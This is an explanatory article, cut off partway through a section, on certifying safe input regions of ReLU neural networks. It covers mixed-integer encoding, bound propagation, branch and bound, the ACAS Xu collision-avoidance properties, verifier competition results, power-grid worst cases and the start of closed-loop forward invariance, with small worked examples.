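# Certified safe input regions of neural networks and their use in control design

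## What a certified input region is and how it is proved

A certified input region of a neural network is a set of inputs for which someone has proved that the network's outputs always meet a stated requirement. The idea comes from neural network verification, which applies methods for proving software and hardware correct to trained networks. It matters most where a network controls a machine. A network that advises a pilot or flies a drone receives a few sensor readings (distances, speeds, angles), and engineers can often say beforehand which outputs would be dangerous for which readings. Training alone does not guarantee that the network avoids those outputs. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) note in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that trained networks frequently violate such requirements, and that even very accurate ones fail on inputs that closely resemble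 their training data.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, an experimental set of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and four turns. One requirement is that a network must advise one of the turns, no matter which, when the intruder is dangerously close. This requirement covers a continuous range of inputs, and because there are infinitely many of them, only a proof can show that the network meets it for all of them.

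### Networks, specifications and regions

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. With input x, a network with n hidden layers computes

z₀ = x, zₖ = ReLU(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, n, f(x) = c·zₙ + d.

Training adjusts the entries of the matrices Wₖ and c and the vectors bₖ and d. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, applies ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) to each entry separately. A neuron is active if the input to its ReLU is positive, in which case it outputs that value unchanged; otherwise it outputs zero. The formula is linear in x for any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its pieces have flat boundaries. The proof techniques below all use this structure.

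The specification is the requirement on the output, written as a mathematical condition. Flinkow and colleagues give its general form: for every x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds. P describes the inputs covered, usually as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and Q describes the acceptable outputs. Q may combine several conditions, but verifiers can reduce them all to checking whether some number F(x) is positive throughout a box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction. Conditions joined by "and" are proved separately. For conditions joined by "or", it is enough to prove any one of them on each small part of the box.

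The safe set consists of all inputs in the domain whose outputs meet the specification, whether or not anyone has proved that they do. A certified region is a part of the safe set for which a proof exists. The safe set is fixed once training ends, but further proofs can enlarge the certified region without any change to the network. An input whose output breaks the specification is a violation, and the violation rate is the fraction of the domain's volume made up of violations.

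A property of the network's output concerns a single decision, such as whether the network returns an acceptable action for a given input. In a closed loop, each action changes the next input, so a closed-loop property concerns the machine's behavior over time. One example is forward invariance, which means that the machine never leaves a certain set of states. Proving a closed-loop property requires a model of the machine in addition to the network.

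### A network small enough to check by hand

Take one input x, two hidden neurons and the output

f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x),

with the specification f(x) > 0 on the domain [−2, 4]. The first neuron switches on at x = 1 and the second switches off at x = 0, so there are three cases.

- For x < 0 only the second neuron is active, and f(x) = 2 + 2x. This is positive exactly when x > −1.
- For 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 neither neuron is active, and f(x) = 2.
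- For x > 1 only the first neuron is active, and f(x) = 3 − x. This is positive exactly when x < 3.

The safe set is the open interval (−1, 3). Both endpoints violate the specification because f equals zero there, so a certifiable closed interval can come arbitrarily close to −1 and 3 but cannot include them. The safe set has length 4 in a domain of length 6, or two thirds of the volume. The violations fill [−2, −1] and [3, 4], so the violation rate is one third.

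Nobody can do this by hand for 300 neurons and five inputs.

### Why testing points cannot certify a region

A test establishes that the network behaves well at one point. Between two tested points, however close, a ReLU network can dip and recover, and three extra neurons are enough to make it do so. The expression

(3/w)·[ReLU(x − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)]

is a triangular spike of height 3, centred on c, with a base of width 2w, and it is zero everywhere else. Subtract it from f with c = 0.5 and w = 0.00015. The new network agrees with f except on an interval of width 0.0003, and in the middle of that interval its output falls to −1. The violations occupy a width of 0.0001. Now suppose an engineer tests 10,000 points drawn at random from [−0.5, 2.5]. Each has one chance in 30,000 of hitting a violation, so all 10,000 tests pass with a probability of about 72 per cent.

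Testers can search more cleverly by following the network's slope downhill towards a violation, but away from the spike the slope gives no sign that the spike exists. A benchmark called SoundnessBench tests verifiers on problems where the requirement seems to hold but has hidden violations that slope-following search struggles to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the benchmark's latest results. On its 60 problems, the leading verifier found 45 valid violations, while SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline that searches by slope and then tries a quick proof, found none.

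Sampling is still useful because it finds many violations with little computation. With suitable statistical methods, it also yields an estimated region, judged safe with a stated probability of error. SobolBox, a sampling tool in the same competition, reports that a requirement holds when its samples and local searches find no violation. Its developer calls those answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox received no penalties for wrong answers on the ACAS Xu problems, but it received two in 21 on a benchmark of image-generating networks.

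### Encoding the network as a mixed-integer program

The first proof technique searches for a violation by minimising f over the input region. If the minimum is positive, the region is certified; otherwise, the minimising input is a violation. This optimisation problem is linear except for the ReLUs, and each ReLU has only two modes, so one 0-or-1 variable can represent it.

Suppose a neuron receives z and passes on a = ReLU(z), and that z is known to lie between ℓ and u, with ℓ < 0 < u. Introduce a binary variable δ and require

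a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·δ, a ≤ z − ℓ·(1 − δ).

When δ = 1, the last condition becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, which satisfies a ≥ 0 only if z ≥ 0. When δ = 0, the third condition becomes a ≤ 0. Together with a ≥ 0, this gives a = 0, which satisfies a ≥ z only if z ≤ 0. In each case the other upper limit holds automatically, so the four linear conditions and the binary variable reproduce the ReLU exactly. Optimisers call these big-M constraints, after the large constant M that switches a condition off. Here −ℓ and u serve as that constant.

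For the small network on the region [−0.5, 2.5], the first neuron receives x − 1, which lies in [−1.5, 1.5], and the second receives −x, which lies in [−2.5, 0.5]. The program is to minimise 2 − a₁ − 2a₂ subject to

- a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x − 1, a₁ ≤ 1.5·δ₁, a₁ ≤ x − 1 + 1.5·(1 − δ₁);
- a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ −x, a₂ ≤ 0.5·δ₂, a₂ ≤ −x + 2.5·(1 − δ₂).

The binary variables have four possible settings. With both at 0, x lies in [0, 1] and the objective is 2. With δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0, x lies in [1, 2.5] and the minimum is 0.5, at x = 2.5. With δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 1, x lies in [−0.5, 0] and the minimum is 1. With both at 1, x would have to be at least 1 and at most 0, so no solution exists. The overall minimum is 0.5, so [−0.5, 2.5] is a certified region. On the full domain [−2, 4], the same program returns a violation, because the minimum is f = −2, at x = −2.

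With 300 neurons there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ settings, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so real solvers avoid listing them all. They first let each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that computers solve fast. Its minimum is never above the true minimum, so a positive result completes the proof. Otherwise the solver fixes one δ, first at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for each case. How well this works depends on the limits ℓ and u. The relaxed program allows a neuron's output to be as high as u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). At z = 0, where the true output is 0, limits of −3 and 3 allow an output of up to 1.5. Loose limits of −100 and 100 allow up to 50, and the relaxed program then proves almost nothing.

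*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes the well-known verifier Marabou and its predecessor Reluplex as tools that reduce verification to constraint solving for piecewise-linear networks. Such tools reason about the two modes of each ReLU, whether or not they use a general mixed-integer optimiser. Li and colleagues object that mixed-integer methods suit only relatively shallow networks with ReLU-like units, and that solver-based methods in general make poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once.

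### Bound propagation

The second technique is faster but inexact. It passes bounds on the input through the layers to get guaranteed bounds on the output, and certifies the region if the lower bound on f is positive.

Its simplest version treats every neuron separately. For x in [−0.5, 2.5], ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.5 and ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 0.5, so f is at least 2 − 1.5 − 2·0.5 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, since the true minimum is 0.5. The calculation combines the first neuron's worst case, at x = 2.5, with the second's, at x = −0.5, although no single input produces both.

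Linear bound propagation keeps track of x and so avoids much of this loss. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For a neuron whose input z can take both signs, the upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU, which gives ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will serve as the lower one. The procedure then starts at the output and works back to the input. Where a neuron enters the formula with a negative weight, its upper line gives the lower limit on f; where the weight is positive, its lower line does. Both weights in the small network are negative, so only upper lines matter:

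- ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.5x + 0.25 on [−0.5, 2.5];
- ReLU(−x) ≤ (2.5 − x)/6 on [−0.5, 2.5].

Substitution gives f(x) ≥ 11/12 − x/6. This lower bound decreases as x grows, so its minimum on the region is 0.5, at x = 2.5. This certifies the region in one pass, without binary variables.

The result is exact here because the small network takes its smallest value at an end of the interval, where the lines touch the ReLUs. The bound is loose in the middle of the interval. At x = 1 it gives 0.75, while f(1) = 2. This slack compounds in a network with many layers, because the limits for one layer determine how tightly the lines fit in the next. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier of this family, removes some of the slack by adjusting the slopes α to make the final bound as high as it can. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training. The method also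 covers functions other than ReLU, such as sines and products, wherever straight lines can enclose them.

### Branch and bound

When the bound on a region comes out inconclusive, a verifier can cut the region in two and bound each half. This is branch and bound. The neuron-by-neuron limits that failed above succeed after a single cut at the midpoint, x = 1:

| Interval | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(−x) | Lower limit on f |
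|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 2.5] | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 |
| [−0.5, 1] | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| [1, 2.5] | 0 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

On each half one of the two neurons can no longer switch on, so its uncertainty disappears. Smaller pieces have fewer undecided neurons, and the lines fit better around those that remain. The region is certified when every piece has a positive lower limit. (A verifier that keeps the proved pieces, instead of stopping at the first violation, can map the whole safe set this way.)

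When a network has several inputs, the verifier must also choose which side of the box to cut. The obvious rule is to halve the longest side. α,β-CROWN more often multiplies the length of each side by the size of that input's coefficient in the current linear bound, and cuts the side with the largest product. It can bound tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a GPU. But cutting the input space becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Ten slices per input make 100,000 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 10³⁰ for thirty inputs. For image networks, verifiers therefore branch on neurons. They bound the network once with a given neuron active and once with it inactive, as a mixed-integer solver does when it fixes δ. The two families of methods now overlap. For example, α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, along with tight values for ℓ and u.

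According to Li and colleagues, a verifier usually starts with a quick search for a violation. If it finds none, it runs a single pass of bound propagation, and it uses branch and bound only if that pass is inconclusive. If it reaches the time limit without an answer, it returns "unknown".

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of certainty

A verifier is sound if its proofs are never wrong, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A single pass of bound propagation is sound but incomplete. The mixed-integer encoding is, in theory, both sound and complete, because there are finitely many patterns of active neurons and the solver treats each one exactly.

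Splitting the input space is almost a complete method. If the minimum of f on a region is strictly positive, small enough pieces always prove that f is positive throughout it. The method can fail to terminate when the minimum is exactly zero. For the small network on the region [−1, 0], the only violation is at −1, where f is zero. However often a verifier halves the interval, the leftmost piece still contains −1 and the lower bound on f over that piece is still zero, so a verifier that never tests −1 itself will keep splitting forever.

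A certified region requires soundness but not completeness, because an unsound verifier may certify unsafe inputs. An incomplete verifier leaves some safe inputs uncertified, so whoever relies on the region loses a little performance.

Every known complete method can be very slow in the worst case, because deciding whether a region contains a violation is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer can be checked quickly given the right hint. Here the hint is a pattern of active neurons, and checking it takes one linear program. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. All known algorithms for such problems have worst-case running times that grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

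The proof takes a problem already known to be NP-complete and rewrites it as a network. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Represent true by 1 and false by 0. The neuron ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, so an output y₁ equal to 1 minus the sum of all such neurons reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds. The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, and a second output has to exclude those. For each variable x the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between, so let y₂ be the sum of these expressions. The clauses have a solution if and only if some input in the box gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that always decided this quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly too. (A certificate is the "no" answer to the question,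 and in general it has no short hint to check.)

Ladner and colleagues report on SAT ReLU, a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT in networks with one hidden layer and the same number of neurons as this construction. It has 100 formulas, each with a known answer and up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved every one. NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so a controller with five inputs may still be easy to verify.

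### Where verifiers stood in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have competed since 2020 in an annual contest, VNN-COMP, whose organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and the 2026 contest ranked thirteen. α,β-CROWN won in both years. The table gives the results of the top six tools of 2026 on the 3,373 problems of the main track.

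| Tool | Place 2025 | Place 2026 | Problems settled, 2026 | Penalties, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |

Marabou appears in neither ranking, so the contest gives no current comparison with the leaders. The winner settled 94 per cent of the problems. The ACAS Xu results are more informative for control. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days and some never finished.

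A network's size alone does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of them let only a single pixel vary. It proved only 123 of 200 on two vision transformers, which have a more intricate design but fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The comparison is not quite fair, because the transformer benchmark excludes problems that simple bound propagation could already prove.

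The penalties count both invalid violations and false proofs, but only a false proof would invalidate a certified region. The contest cannot detect every false proof, because the right answer to most problems is unknown and a claim that a requirement holds is accepted unless another tool produces a violation. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known violations, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

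A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to produce Vibecheck in two months, and it came second without a penalty. Its clean record over 3,108 answers is good evidence that the program is reliable, but it doesn't rule out errors on other problems, just as testing a network at 3,108 points doesn't rule out failures at other points. As a long-term goal, the organisers want verifiers to accompany each claim that a requirement holds with a proof that another program can check. George and colleagues have built part of this in TorchLean, where the proof assistant Lean checks the bounds that an outside verifier supplies against a formal definition of the network. A user of such a system has to trust the small checker and the definition of the network, but not the verifier that found the proof.

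## Proving a property on a region fixed in advance, 2017 to 2021

The first proofs about realistic networks were narrow. An engineer chose a region of inputs and a requirement, and a verifier proved that the network met the requirement throughout the region, found a violation, or ran out of time. Much of this early work used the ACAS Xu networks.

### Why a lookup table became 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table. Its designers scored each advisory in advance for a very large number of encounters, so the aircraft only had to look up its current situation and pick the advisory with the best score. The table took up more than 2 GB, and certified aircraft computers have limited memory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) recount in *Reluplex* that researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table's scores in less than 3 MB. The networks also give a score for every input,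 including those between the table's entries, so they sometimes perform better than the table.

Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet;
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own;
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second;
- τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation;
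- the previous advisory.

The designers picked nine values of τ and trained one network for each combination of τ and previous advisory, 45 in total. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The four turns are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

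### One property in full

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, φ₁ to φ₁₀, for these networks. φ₃ concerns a head-on encounter at close range. For every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π, 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

(angles in radians), the scores must satisfy

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

"Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The verifier searches the box for a counterexample, which is an input where y_clear is no higher than any of the other four scores. These four conditions are linear, so they can be added directly to the encoding of the network.

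The region fills only about one part in 40 million of the networks' input domain. It also lies very late in the encounter, when the two aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 to 2,400 feet per second and would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees in that time. A proof of φ₃ therefore shows that the network gives a sensible answer in an obviously dangerous situation, but not that the aircraft avoids a collision. Bak and Tran (2022) similarly object that most work on ACAS Xu does not settle the collision risk over a whole encounter.

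### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex made 300 possible by delaying the split of each ReLU into its active and inactive cases. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, and gives each neuron one variable for its input and one for its output. The simplex method first finds values that meet all the linear conditions, even if some outputs are not the ReLU of their inputs. Reluplex then repairs those neurons, along with any linear conditions that the repairs break. It splits the problem into the two cases for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times.

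The small network from the previous section, f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x), shows why a few splits can be enough. Suppose Reluplex searches [−0.5, 2.5] for an input with f(x) ≤ 0. The limits on x imply that the first neuron's output a₁ is at most 1.5 and the second neuron's output a₂ is at most 0.5. The linear conditions alone allow x = 0, a₁ = 1.5 and a₂ = 0.25, which would make f equal to 0, but the first neuron receives −1 at x = 0 and has to output 0. If the repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits on this neuron. When the neuron is inactive, a₁ = 0 and f is at least 2 − 2·0.5 = 1. When it is active, x is at least 1, so the second neuron outputs 0 and f is at least 0.5. Neither case allows a violation, so Reluplex doesn't have to split on the second neuron. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others.

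The Reluplex paper compared its solver with existing ones on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi, which used a mixed-integer encoding, solved three. The comparison probably understates what mixed-integer methods could do, because the encoding used one very large constant M for every neuron instead of tight limits ℓ and u, which would have helped most.

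The main experiment tested the ten properties. The times in the table leave out the questions on which Reluplex ran out of time.

| Property | Networks proved | Networks refuted | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁: intruder distant and much slower, score for "clear" at most 1500 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| φ₂: same situation, "clear" never the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| φ₃: intruder ahead and approaching, "clear" not the best | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
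| φ₄: intruder ahead and slower, flying the same way, "clear" not the best | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| φ₅: intruder near and approaching from the left, "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| φ₆: intruder sufficiently far away, "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| φ₇: large vertical separation, no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| φ₈: large vertical separation after "weak left", "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
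| φ₉: intruder near after "weak right", "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| φ₁₀: intruder far away, "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 cases and refuted 36, in about ten days of computing. Most of the refutations were of φ₂ and were harmless. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues decided that this was acceptable, so the fault lay in the requirement. The violation of φ₈ was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested this disagreement, and the team planned to retrain the network.

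Proofs took much longer for larger regions. Reluplex never finished checking φ₇, which covers the whole input domain. In another experiment, the team tested whether a network gives the same advisory for all inputs within a distance δ of a chosen point. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. Reluplex also calculated with rounded numbers, so its developers could not rule out false proofs caused by rounding.

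The run times are now outdated, as the ACAS Xu results of the 2026 competition showed. Bound propagation with branch and bound overtook Reluplex. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) lists α,β-CROWN, which uses this approach, as the winner of every competition from 2021 to 2024. A MathWorks tutorial, *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, now shows users of a commercial toolbox how to check these networks and compare them with the lookup tables.

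### Letting data propose the regions

Writing a region by hand requires someone who knows where the network ought to behave uniformly. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, used labelled data to suggest such regions. Their method starts from k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into k groups around k centres. It alternately assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its group, until the groups stop changing. DeepSafe then works as follows:

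1. It sets k to the number of different labels and runs k-means on all inputs whose correct label is known.
2. If a group contains several labels, it runs k-means again inside that group, and repeats this until every group has a single label.
3. It describes each group by its centre and by the distance from there to the group's farthest member. The resulting ball is a candidate region.
4. For each wrong label, it asks Reluplex whether the network gives that label to any input in the candidate region.

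The second step assumes that if all known points in a dense group share a label, the unknown points between them probably should too. Checking each wrong label separately can prove a region safe against that label even if it is not safe against others. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness. In their example, a car may tolerate a network that mistakes some green lights for yellow, as long as a proof shows that it never mistakes green for red. In tests on handwritten digits and an ACAS Xu network, they proved some regions completely safe and others safe only against particular labels, and also found several violations.

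The weakness is that the specification is a guess from data. Near the edge of a group there may be few known points, and the correct label may change there, in which case a reported violation is correct behavior. For ACAS Xu the lookup table can settle such doubts, but for most image tasks a person has to check. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes using regions of this kind as assumptions about the network in a proof about the whole system. Later methods search for the largest ball on which a verifier can prove the property, instead of taking the ball's size from the data.

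### Regions that nobody can write down

With camera images, even a candidate region is hard to define, because "the road bends to the right" does not translate into limits on pixel values. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* for an Audi network that computes from an image where a car should drive next. They trained a second network to recognise right-hand bends from the neuron values in one of the first network's late layers. The proof covers only the first network from that layer onward. It must show that no possible combination of neuron values in that layer makes the second network report a right-hand bend while the first steers far to the left.

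A proof covering every combination of neuron values would fail, because it would include many that no real image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data, and sometimes the range of differences between neighbouring neurons, and assumed that real images stay within these limits. While the car drives, a monitor warns if an image falls outside them.

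Under this assumption they proved that the network never steers far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead there, and suspected that the cause was the network itself. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network was hardly more accurate than chance, probably because the late layers no longer contain that information. The proof also holds only with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a bend which the recogniser misses, so the result lies somewhere between a certified region and an estimated one.

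### Putting the certified region in charge

A warning is of little use unless another controller can take over. Control engineers already had a design for this, the Simplex architecture, which runs a complex controller only inside a region where a simpler, trusted controller could still keep the system safe. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) argue in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* that such safety architectures are among the most promising ways to make autonomous systems meet their specifications, since nobody will ever verify every part of such a system.

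*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) applied this idea to ACAS Xu. Earlier proposals had replaced the whole lookup table with networks. Damour and colleagues kept a small part of the table as a fallback controller and used proofs to decide when it is needed. They also changed the specification, requiring the networks to agree with the table because it is part of the collision-avoidance standard. In their view, the ten properties of 2017 have no explicit link to that standard and are not enough for certification.

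The table's own grid divides the input space. Neighbouring grid points form the corners of a box, and for each box l the requirement is

decisions NN(l) ⊆ decisions LUT(l).

The left side is the set of advisories the network gives anywhere in the box, and the right side is the set the table gives there. In 87 per cent of the boxes the table gives only one advisory, so a network that passes gives that advisory throughout the box. The requirement is looser in the other boxes. If the table gives "clear of conflict" at one corner and "weak left" at another, a network that swaps the two can still pass.

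To limit the number of boxes, the team set τ to 0 and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the aircraft and 414 for the intruder. They regarded this as the worst case in most situations, because decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. The remaining inputs, distance and the two angles, give 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation tool, checked them all in about 15 minutes per network design. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then took 48 to 63 hours on the undecided boxes. Most of the difficult boxes lie where the table orders an avoiding turn, because competing advisories have nearly equal scores there.

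In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current encounter. The module uses the network's output if the network passed in that box, and otherwise switches to the stored part of the original table.

Damour and colleagues put the full table at 4 GB and the original 45 networks at 150 MB, but the layer sizes support Katz and colleagues' much lower figure for the networks. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, so all 45 need 2.4 MB at four bytes per number. The failed boxes for the original design add 974 kB at 24 bytes per box, which would bring the total to about 3.4 MB, less than a thousandth of the table's size. Twenty-four bytes are just enough for the two corners that define a box, so storing the table's scores for these boxes would take more memory. For two newly trained designs, Damour and colleagues report only about 4 kB of failed boxes, which is hard to reconcile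 with their remark that the boxes take up one order of magnitude less memory than the networks.

Later results from the same line of research suggest that larger fallbacks are needed. Pagetti (2023) reports in *CertifAI* that the original networks passed in 84 per cent of the 304,000 boxes and that networks trained in three other ways passed in 90 to 94 per cent. Even the best of these left about 18,000 boxes, or some 430 kB, to the table. Training also greatly affected how long the proofs took, from five days for the original networks to 26 minutes for the fastest alternative.

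Pagetti also gives results without the fixed speeds, which increases the number of boxes 121-fold, to 36.8 million. Checking the original networks would take more than a year. One alternative passed in 92.9 per cent of the boxes after three days, and another in 93.4 per cent after 29 days. The second leaves about 2.4 million boxes to the fallback, which would need 97 MB to store their corners alone, at four bytes per number. That is far larger than the networks, but only about a fortieth of the full table.

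Damour and colleagues meant the design to persuade regulators, and they presented their case as a structured argument with 120 elements. Gabreau and colleagues developed that argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), for an aviation standard that was still in preparation.

### Worst cases in power grids

Power engineers reached the same kind of proof from a different problem. Grid operators repeatedly solve an optimal power flow problem: given the demand at each point of the grid, find the cheapest output for every generator that respects the limits of the equipment. A trained network can predict the answer much faster than an optimiser can compute it, but the prediction may break a limit. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, asked how badly this can go wrong. Take the limits on generator output as an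 example. If D is the set of demand patterns under study, pᵢ(d) the predicted output of generator i and pᵢᵐᵃˣ its limit, the worst overload is

max over d in D and over i of pᵢ(d) − pᵢᵐᵃˣ.

The ReLU encoding from the previous section turns this maximization into a mixed-integer program. If the maximum is zero or less, D is a certified region for this requirement. If it is positive, it is the size of the largest violation, which gives more information than knowing only that the requirement fails. Venzke and colleagues used similar programs to find how far a prediction can be from the true optimum and how much extra money it can cost.

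The tests covered grids with up to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The guaranteed worst-case violation was up to ten times as large as the worst that conventional methods had found, and it occurred at the boundary of the network's training domain.

Random tests rarely come near such a boundary when there are many inputs. Suppose 30 loads vary independently between 0 and 1, and the network overloads a generator by whatever amount their sum exceeds 20. The worst overload is 10, when every load is at its maximum. But in 10,000 random tests, the largest sum is typically about 21, so the largest overload is only about 1.

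The location of the worst cases also led Venzke and colleagues to a remedy. They trained the network on a larger domain than the region where it would be used, so that the boundary of the training data lay outside that region, and the guaranteed worst case shrank. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) went beyond these linear programs to the nonlinear AC power flow equations in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) aimed to improve the worst-case guarantee during training.

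### How much of the region is bad

A single violation is enough to refute a property, so a refutation does not show how common violations are. The one Reluplex found for φ₈ could have been an isolated error or one of many that filled half the region. In the small network, violations make up one third of all inputs on [−2, 4]. With the narrow spike added, they make up only one input in 30,000 on [−0.5, 2.5]. A verifier that stops at the first violation refutes the property in both cases, although an engineer might discard the first network and keep the second, excluding a small part of the region.

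Dividing the domain into boxes reduces the uncertainty about the share of bad inputs but does not remove it. The hybrid ACAS Xu design uses the table for a whole box even if only one input in it is bad, so the failed boxes give an upper limit on the share of bad inputs, and the true share may be far lower. Calculating that limit requires the volumes of the boxes, because a percentage of boxes is the same percentage of the domain only if all boxes are equally large. The power-grid programs measure the size of the worst violation, but not whether large overloads occur for a handful of demand patterns or for most of them. Finding the share requires mapping all the bad inputs, as researchers later did when they computed exact preimages for ACAS Xu networks.

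## Extending the proof from the network to the feedback loop, 2019 to 2024

Even if the network's action is acceptable everywhere in a certified region, that action may move the machine out of the region. Whether this happens depends on the plant, which is what control engineers call the system that a controller steers.

### One certified region, two plants

Take the small network from the first section, f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x), and use it as a controller. The input x is now the state of a plant and the output is the action, u = f(x). The specification is still f(x) > 0, so the safe set is still (−1, 3). Suppose that one plant adds the whole action to its state and another adds only half of it:

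- first plant: x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t);
- second plant: x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t)/2.

Substituting the three pieces of f gives the next state in each case.

| Current state | Next state, first plant | Next state, second plant |
|---|---|---|
| −1 < x < 0 | 3x + 2 | 2x + 1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x + 2 | x + 1 |
| 1 < x < 3 | 3 | (x + 3)/2 |

With the first plant, a state starting at 0.5 moves to 2.5 and then to 3, where f is zero and the specification fails. Every other starting state in the safe set also ends at 3. Below zero, each step triples the distance from −1, so even a state starting at −0.99 reaches 1.43 after five steps and 3 after the sixth. With the second plant, a state starting at 0.5 moves to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Beyond 1, each step halves the distance to 3, so no state starting in the safe set ever reaches 3.

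The network, the specification and the safe set are identical in both cases, so any proof about the network alone applies equally to both systems.

The property that separates them is forward invariance. Write the plant as x(t + 1) = F(x(t), u(t)). A set S of states is forward invariant if

F(x, f(x)) lies in S for every x in S.

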